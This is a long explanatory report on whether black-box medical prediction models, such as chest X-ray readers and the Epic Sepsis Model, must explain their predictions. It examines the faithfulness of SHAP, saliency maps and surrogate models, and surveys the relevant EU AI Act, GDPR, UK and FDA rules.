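# Explanation requirements for black-box models in medicine, and the limits of SHAP, saliency maps and surrogate models

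## Black-box predictions in medicine and the kinds of explanation on offer

A medical prediction model is a computer program that takes patient data, such as an X-ray image or laboratory values, and returns an estimate, for example the likelihood of a lung nodule or the risk that an infection will lead to organ failure. Developers build most current models by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Doctors, lawyers and computer scientists disagree over whether regulators should require an explanation of each prediction, and over whether the usual methods can produce one that accurately describes how the model made the prediction.

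The number of such products has grown quickly. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, 331 of them that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. Much medical AI is clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

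### Two systems in use

Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a fairly typical program for chest X-rays. It covers ten findings, including nodules, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung, and marks each one on the image with a percentage likelihood. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (Giuliani, Masci and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the program on 500 examinations from a clinic in Rome. It caught 96.9% of the findings, far more than the two junior radiologists in the study did, but raised many more false alarms. The senior radiologist who set the reference standard had the software's help, which probably makes its results look better than they are. In one 45-year-old patient, it marked two findings that the junior radiologists had not seen and the senior radiologist did not confirm, a nodule on the right and a patch of dense lung on the left.

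A radiologist who sees a mark like that will want to know what produced it, but the program's internals don't explain it. The image enters a neural network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image, multiplies the values by the weights, adds the products, and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same. After some thirty layers, ten final channels each yield a score for one finding. The weights were learned from 146,717 radiographs from a hospital in Seoul rather than chosen by a programmer, and hardly any of them corresponds to something a radiologist would recognise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that such networks contain millions of nonlinear parameters, which makes direct inspection impractical. Given enough time, someone with the complete file could recompute any output by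 hand and still not know why the network produced it.

The Epic Sepsis Model uses health records to predict sepsis, which is organ failure brought on by the body's response to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call the model "perhaps the most widely implemented" machine-learning model in health care. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite the vendor's figure of 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient from vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses, medication, nursing assessments and other entries. An alert appears when the score passes the hospital's threshold.

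The score is not a probability, and its meaning varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that, at a threshold of 25, about six hospital stays had a false alert for every one with a true alert.

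Version 2 is an ensemble of decision trees with 66 input features. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above some value, that ends in a small number. The score comes from the sum of these numbers. The training algorithm adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Anyone can read a single tree, but ensembles commonly contain hundreds. The same feature appears in many of them, and its effect in each tree depends on the answers to the other questions.

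Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, cites Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by secrecy, by the onlooker's lack of technical skill, and by the complexity of the model itself. The two versions of the sepsis model illustrate it. Version 1 was a logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of inputs, so any statistician could have understood it if the weights had been published. Publishing the trees of version 2 would not make that model as easy to understand. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it relied partly on a doctor's existing suspicion of infection, which a reader could have spotted from the list of inputs.

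Still, version 1 performed poorly in external validation, which tests a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 performed better at all four health systems they studied. Epic also addressed earlier flaws in method and let hospitals retune version 2 on their own records, so the comparison does not show that unreadable models are inherently more accurate.

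### Four things that "explanation" can mean

*The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, compares medical software with a consultant whom a colleague can ask "why?" It recalls MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that recommended antibiotics and could answer that question by retracing its calculation for the user. MYCIN used rules taken from medical knowledge, so an account of its calculation was also a medical argument. With machine-learned models, describing the calculation no longer provides a medical argument, and people who ask for "an explanation" may be asking for quite different things.

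People who ask for an explanation may want a description of the whole model. The standard form is a model card, which sets out a model's purpose, data, testing and limits. According to *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, doctors and patients need similar information: where the data came from, the risk of bias, how well the model performs and how uncertain it is. A card for the sepsis model could list its rate of six false alerts for every true one, but a nurse could not use the card to find out why the alert went off for a particular patient.

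Or they may want a model that needs no separate explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read how each input changes the output. A short decision tree qualifies, and so does a logistic regression with a manageable number of inputs. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention weights, which are numbers inside some language models. Many researchers had taken these weights as a built-in record of which words mattered, until later work cast doubt on that reading.

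Much of the dispute concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made a prediction. The three dominant tools are SHAP, saliency maps and surrogate models. SHAP and saliency maps are attribution methods, which give each input a score for its contribution to the output.

- SHAP values divide the gap between one patient's prediction and a baseline average among the inputs, by a rule from game theory. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, illustrate them with a patient at 15% risk where the average is 10%: age adds two points, blood pressure adds four, and current medication takes one away.
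- A saliency map is an attribution for images, a heat map whose warm colours fall on the regions that, according to the method, mattered to the output. Some methods compute the colours from the network's internal signals, others by switching off parts of the network and recording how the output changes.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of the black box, so that people can read the imitation in place of the original. A global surrogate covers all patients, while a local one (LIME is the best-known method) covers only cases close to a single patient.

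Finally, people may want medical reasons. A consultant who recommends antibiotics will point to the fever, the falling blood pressure and what untreated sepsis does to the kidneys. These are facts about the patient and the disease, not about how the consultant thinks. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) holds that an explanation in medicine must support intervention by helping clinicians work out what to change. Attributions do not do this by themselves. An attribution can show that a high lactate level raised the sepsis score, but lowering the lactate might do nothing for the patient.

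Hildt describes a British tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that gives medical reasons for its decisions. It combines a machine-learned model with if-then rules that its developers wrote from national guidance and interviews with one experienced clinician. The tool returns a yes or a no only when the model and the rules agree, and otherwise refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Because the rules help determine the result, citing them gives part of the actual basis for the decision, though interviews with a single clinician are limited support for the rules.

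Medical reasons and accounts of a model are easy to confuse. Hildt also discusses a study in which three neural networks graded Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%, while LIME flagged partly different brain regions for each network. Hildt finds this counterintuitive because medical knowledge suggests the regions should be the same every time. The three sets of regions do look inadequate as medical reasons, but they could all be correct as accounts of three differently built networks, or all be wrong. The accuracy figures don't show whether LIME described the networks correctly.

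### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Fidelity is a narrower term for how often a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. But Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), who work in an FDA laboratory, use "fidelity" in *Evaluating Explainability* for what Jacovi and Goldberg call "faithfulness".

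An invented example shows how much these can differ. A hospital's risk model takes blood pressure, other vital signs and a code for the patient's ward as inputs. Most of the patients who deteriorated in the training data were in intensive care, and the model's output depends only on the ward code. The code is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. An analyst who wants an explanation in clinical terms fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs, using only the vital signs. The tree splits on low blood pressure, because nearly everyone in intensive care has it.

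The tree and the model agree on 97 out of 100 patients, so fidelity is high. The explanation "high risk because of low blood pressure" is also plausible to a doctor, but it is false. If the hospital moves a stable patient into an intensive-care bed because the ward is full, the model's score jumps, while the tree still returns a low risk because the patient's blood pressure is still normal. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find underlies much of the research. It fails here because the tree and the model almost always make the same predictions but use different reasoning.

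An explanation can also be accurate but look implausible. Lago and colleagues imagine a heat map that highlights patient information in the background of an image instead of the tumour. Radiologists would find it absurd, yet it could accurately describe a flawed classifier. Anyone who rejects implausible explanations will therefore discard the ones that reveal such faults.

Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask users, or compute how well a heat map overlaps with a radiologist's outline of the lesion. They cannot ask users about faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. The results can differ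 between tasks and models, and a November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because every simplification loses something, and they propose grading faithfulness by degree instead. A regulator who took that advice would have to decide how much inaccuracy to accept in an explanation.

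### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Clinicians have to decide whether to act on a model's output for a particular patient. An explanation would let them compare the reasons for a prediction with their own judgement and tell the patient something understandable. Hildt gives the example of a neural network in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without explaining the alerts. On recorded calls, the network had been faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt suspects that the lack of explanations contributed, but nobody has studied the reasons, and poor training or the many false alerts could explain the result equally well.

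An explanation can help a clinician without accurately describing the model, however. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every explanation misdescribed the model. Unfaithful explanations are more often a danger, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that plausible ones may deceive users about how a model behaves.

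Patients need enough understanding to give informed consent and to trust their doctors. Someone who has just been diagnosed with Alzheimer's will want reasons, most likely medical ones, that a layperson can follow. Developers use explanations to find faults. If an explanation shows that a model performs badly for a group of patients because the training data included too few of them, the developer can collect more data from that group. For this purpose, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it leads the developer to fix the wrong thing.

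Regulators want evidence that they can audit and reproduce, and a common standard for comparing products. A model card may serve them better than a large number of heat maps. According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), lawyers see explainable systems as a way to look "under the hood", prevent injury and determine who was at fault. Courts become involved after the harm, and to apportion blame between doctor, hospital and manufacturer, they need to know what the model computed at the time. A persuasive but inaccurate explanation could put the liability on the wrong party.

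There are three competing positions on what the rules should require. Supporters of a duty to explain hold that clinicians should not have to act on a prediction, nor patients submit to one, without an account of how the model reached it. Those who put performance first would require manufacturers to prove in external validation and clinical trials that a model works, but would not make its use depend on explanations that are so hard to verify. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that the model itself is the explanation.

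## What European and British rules require

Neither the European Union nor Britain has a general rule requiring an explanation for each prediction a medical model makes, but EU law imposes several narrower duties. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires manufacturers to give hospitals what they need to interpret a system's output, and requires hospitals to explain certain decisions to the people affected. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act and relies on its own device and data protection law. None of these laws, and neither of the two leading court rulings on the GDPR, mentions SHAP, saliency maps, surrogate models or any other method of explanation.

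Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data.

| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer, such as a hospital | Output that the deployer can interpret, and instructions for use |
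| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Person whose data it uses | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller | Person whose data it uses | No significant decision by computer alone, with exceptions |
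| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Assessors and users | Clinical evidence, and instructions that state performance and risks |

### What manufacturers owe hospitals

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. Those laws include the ones on medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

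The Medical Device Regulation determines which devices need the outside assessment. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm those decisions could do. All such software must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. A program that marks nodules on chest X-rays or calculates a sepsis score would therefore be high-risk under the AI Act.

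Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, the known risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which is largely what a model card contains. The instructions must also describe any technical ability of the system to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and include information that helps the deployer interpret the output. These last two requirements come closer to explaining a single prediction, but they apply only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose product has no explanation feature could argue that it has nothing to describe.

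The general duty in Article 13 has no such qualifier, but the Act does not define "interpret". On a modest reading, a hospital can interpret a sepsis score of 30 once it knows that 30 is not a probability, how many alerts at that level are false and what staff should do next. A manufacturer could supply all of this without being able to explain why a particular patient scored 30. On a stricter reading, the hospital must also be able to follow the reasons for the score. The preamble supports the stricter reading, since it describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability". Courts use preambles as guidance, but preambles do not create duties, and "appropriate" is vague. Both supporters of a duty to explain and those who put performance first can therefore cite Article 13 in support of their view.

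Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. Awareness is a fairly low bar, since Article 14 does not require a manufacturer to show in a trial that clinicians catch the system's errors. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

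The same article comes closest to mentioning explanation tools. It requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A heat map or a list of SHAP values would presumably count as such a tool, but the article does not require providers to offer one, and it sets no standard of faithfulness for any they do offer. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be correct, which would cover a false general statement about how a model works. It is much less clear that this requirement covers a misleading heat map on one patient's scan.

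The 2017 Medical Device Regulation has no provisions on AI or on explanations. It requires a clinical evaluation, reliable and repeatable performance, and a design that reduces the risk of errors in use. A manufacturer could meet all of these requirements with a model that nobody can interpret, so on this question the regulation is close to the performance-first position. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance that treats the regulation and the AI Act as complementary. Manufacturers must comply with both, but may use a single quality management system and a single set of technical documents.

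### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives patients and other individuals a direct right to an explanation, which Articles 13 and 14 do not. According to the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, taken from the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, a person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

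The hospital owes this explanation, although often only the manufacturer knows how the model works. The hospital has to explain the decision rather than the model. Suppose an emergency department uses software to rank patients, and a man with chest pain waits four hours. The hospital could tell him that the software put him in the third of five categories based on his answers and vital signs, and that a nurse confirmed the ranking. That describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. It is uncertain whether he could also insist on knowing how the software weighed his answers.

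Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III, minus those for critical infrastructure such as water and road traffic. Annex III does not list diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Most medical AI is high-risk through Annex I, so a woman whose tumour an X-ray program missed has no right to an explanation under the AI Act, even though the program belongs to the same high-risk class. Someone whose health insurer used AI to set the premium does have one. The health uses that Annex III includes are all in its fifth point:

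- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare;
- systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance;
- systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or set their priority, or triage emergency patients.

The Copenhagen network that Hildt describes, which analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, would probably come under the last of these. A claim could still fail on the facts. If the network raised no alert and the dispatcher sent no ambulance, a court would have to decide whether the dispatcher had acted on the basis of the network's output.

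Some triage software is also a medical device and so comes under both annexes. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, directs manufacturers of such systems to the assessment procedure for devices. Nothing in it takes the systems out of Annex III, so the patient's right to an explanation under Article 86 should survive. Whether that right applies then depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. Article 86 would apply to a sepsis model sold for ranking patients in the emergency department, but not to the same model sold for monitoring inpatients.

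### When the duties begin

Most of these AI Act duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved the start of the main high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the original date for Annex I as 2 August 2027. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

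Medical devices nevertheless remain under the high-risk rules. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Omnibus removed only machinery from those rules. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, whose products are subject to only a handful of the Act's provisions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed the same move for medical devices, as part of a revision of device law. If this is adopted, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to devices directly, and any duty to make outputs interpretable would have to come through the device rules.

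Older products get a grace period that could last much longer than the postponement. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model rather than each copy, so if the first copy of a chest X-ray program goes on sale in July 2028, a private clinic could buy an unchanged copy in 2031 without the manufacturer ever having complied with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include systems for many public hospitals. Manufacturers that retrain their models regularly will probably lose the exemption sooner, which gives them a reason to leave old models unchanged.

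The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, where device law already provides equal or better protection. Overall protection must not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify the systems and duties concerned in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It could readily find an equivalent in device law for the duty to report accuracy and risks, but would have more difficulty with the duty to make outputs interpretable, for which the Medical Device Regulation has no obvious counterpart.

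Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems that way has been postponed. The grace period also suggests that the right does not yet apply. It protects "operators", which include deployers such as a hospital that uses a system from before December 2027. I think patients cannot yet rely on Article 86, though a court could disagree.

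### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Such a decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to learn that such a decision has taken place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

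The GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions do not cover much of medicine, because most medical AI advises a doctor, who then decides. If the doctor has weighed the advice, the decision is not solely automated. The patient can still request the personal data in the hospital's records, including a risk score, but they might learn only that their score was 30, not how the model calculated it. Article 15(1)(h) applies "at least" to solely automated decisions, wording that could support a wider duty but does not clearly create one.

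A doctor's signature is not always enough, however. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only computed scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that computing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed her an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency would have had no duty to tell her.

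Like the bank, many hospitals buy scores from a vendor and cannot see how the vendor computes them. If a clinic refused a referral to practically everyone below a certain score, a patient could cite SCHUFA to argue that the score was the real decision. The argument would be weak if the doctor examined each patient and often departed from the score. In SCHUFA, the referring court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A patient would need similar evidence, and the hospital holds the records of how often its doctors overrule the software.

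The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

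"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful to the model. In the invented example of the model that relied on the ward code, an explanation based on low blood pressure would be concise and intelligible, but it would not give the patient the principles actually applied. The requirement to be concise limits how faithful an explanation can be, because any short account of several hundred decision trees leaves things out. The Court did not say how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

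The Court's suggestion avoids part of this difficulty. An analyst can lower a patient's lactate value and run the model again to see whether the patient would have stayed below the alert threshold. The answer is true of the model because it comes from the model itself, but it is only a partial account. Someone has to choose which values to change, and changing one laboratory result alone may describe a patient who could not exist. It is an open question whether a list of SHAP values would satisfy the Court, since such a list does not tell the patient what would have changed the outcome.

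The ruling also requires a company that invokes trade secrets to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. If the decision falls under Article 22, the vendor of a proprietary medical score therefore could not refuse an explanation simply by calling the model confidential.

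In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package separate from the AI Omnibus, which did not amend it. The proposal would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would confirm that a company may rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. It would also make abusive access requests easier to refuse. The proposal does not rewrite Article 15(1)(h) or the special restriction on health data, so it would matter more to borrowers than to most patients.

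### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and it kept tighter limits for health data. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both came after Brexit, so British courts may take them into account but need not follow them.

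The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are still the main law for devices. Independent approved bodies assess medium-risk and high-risk devices, while manufacturers of low-risk (Class I) devices declare their own compliance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade-press summary, reports concern that many AI products reach the market by self-declaration and that little is therefore known about their risks and benefits.

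That concern comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025. A year later, after a large public consultation, the Commission published its recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The two chairs write in the foreword that any technology "has to prove its worth", and most of the recommendations concern how to obtain that proof.

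The main proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first run under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in real use. According to HTN, hospitals that can demonstrate they are ready for AI would go first and gather the evidence for full authorisation. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product stayed in use. Manufacturers would report more regularly on performance, including any decline, and could be fined for breaking the rules.

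Staged approval would suit black-box models, because a manufacturer could pass every stage without explaining a single prediction, as long as the model kept performing well. It would also address a weakness of one-off approval. As the sepsis scores illustrate, a threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another.

The Commission is less specific about transparency. HTN lists "user-centred design and transparency for device users" among the Commission's themes, and the MHRA promises health professionals better information and evidence about AI tools in *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, welcomes a related recommendation that the MHRA should advise manufacturers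 on human factors, meaning how people work with a device, during design and testing. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, spoke in the MHRA announcement of being honest about uncertainty so that clinicians can judge when to question an output. A manufacturer could do that by providing error rates and warning about the kinds of patients for whom a device is unsuitable. The Commission also proposes that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care and be able to look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents, but these proposals fall well short of a right to an explanation.

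The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out first steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). This does not change the law, so manufacturers must still comply with the 2002 Regulations. The first practical step is a third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing how to regulate AI devices. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that applications have opened and that this phase will focus on surveillance after products reach the market.

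## What United States rules require

American federal law has no general duty to explain medical predictions either. The closest provision is an exemption that keeps some clinical decision support software outside device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that fails this condition is still lawful, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA mostly asks device makers for evidence of performance. A separate federal rule has required model cards for many predictive tools in health-record software since January 2025, but the government repealed that requirement in October 2026, effective 28 December.

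### The exemption for decision support

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
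2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion leaves open what "the basis" of a recommendation is. The agency gives its reading in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the criterion in other ways. It recommends that the software or its labelling, which includes the instructions for use, provide:

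- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including gaps such as missing or unexpected values.

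The first three items are roughly what a model card contains. Only the last concerns a single prediction, and much of it is about the patient's data rather than the model's reasoning. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows which criteria in the practice guidelines the patient meets. This is easy for a program that follows written guidelines, as MYCIN followed written rules, but an ensemble of several hundred decision trees has no such criteria to show.

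The FDA does not exclude black boxes from the exemption. It wants developers to give adequate background in plain language "regardless of the complexity of the software" and even if the software is proprietary. But another FDA example suggests that background alone may not be enough. In it, a program reads patients' records, including mammography reports, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling identifies the purpose, users and patients, and the decision is not urgent.

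The FDA nevertheless classes this program as a device, for three reasons. The program does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record. Doctors cannot tell whether the developers kept the validation data separate from the training data, or whether the results would hold for their own patients. They also cannot learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Because the FDA considers these failings together, the example does not show that the last one alone would make a program a device. Still, the example is the closest the FDA comes in the guidance to asking for an explanation of each prediction.

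A list of SHAP values would be an obvious way to show the key variables, but the guidance includes no test of whether such a list is faithful to the model. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand a display but not whether it is accurate. In the invented example, doctors would have understood "high risk because of low blood pressure" even though the model relied on a ward code.

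The FDA would not normally check whether the explanation is accurate, because manufacturers judge for themselves whether their software meets the four criteria and do not have to submit it for review if they conclude that it does. The agency can object later, but a convincing and inaccurate explanation could help a product avoid review initially. Supporters of a duty to explain would therefore find the fourth criterion a weak model, because it rewards a manufacturer for offering an explanation without requiring proof that it is true.

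### Urgent decisions and the changes since 2022

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much it discloses, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias, which a later section examines through experiments with clinicians.

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient records to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm. This description fits the Epic Sepsis Model well, though the guidance does not name it. By the FDA's reasoning, the model would be a device even if every score came with a perfectly faithful explanation, because nurses would still have to act on the alert quickly.

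The guidance also contrasts products that the FDA does not intend to regulate with similar ones that it does:

| Product outside the FDA's oversight, if it meets the other criteria | Change that brings it under oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose infections |
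| Drafts a summary, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | It analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | It predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

Each change concerns the data or the time available. A manufacturer could not undo any of them by explaining the predictions better.

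Several of the products on the left would have been devices under the September 2022 guidance, when software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the criterion. But the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A manufacturer can therefore sell some risk scores without FDA review, although the agency could change its enforcement policy again.

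In 2022 the FDA counted an urgent use against software under the third criterion, but it now does so under the fourth. It published the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover references to the old approach. The practical effect is small, since an urgent use still makes the software a device. But the change ties the exclusion more closely to a reason, which is that a doctor without time to review a recommendation has to rely on it.

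The 2026 version slightly loosened the wording on explanations. It recommends a summary of the "general approach", which "could include" the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations, whereas the 2022 version recommended a summary of the logic or methods themselves. The 2026 version also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. More products can now qualify for the exemption, so more manufacturers have a reason to meet the fourth criterion, but they can meet it with a less detailed account of how the model works.

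### Why the exemption leaves out medical images

The first criterion excludes any software that analyses a medical image. The FDA counts measuring a suspected nodule, or telling normal structures from abnormal ones, as analysis. A program like Lunit INSIGHT CXR is therefore a device whether it presents its findings with a heat map, a written reason or no explanation. The same applies to software that analyses heart traces or genetic sequences.

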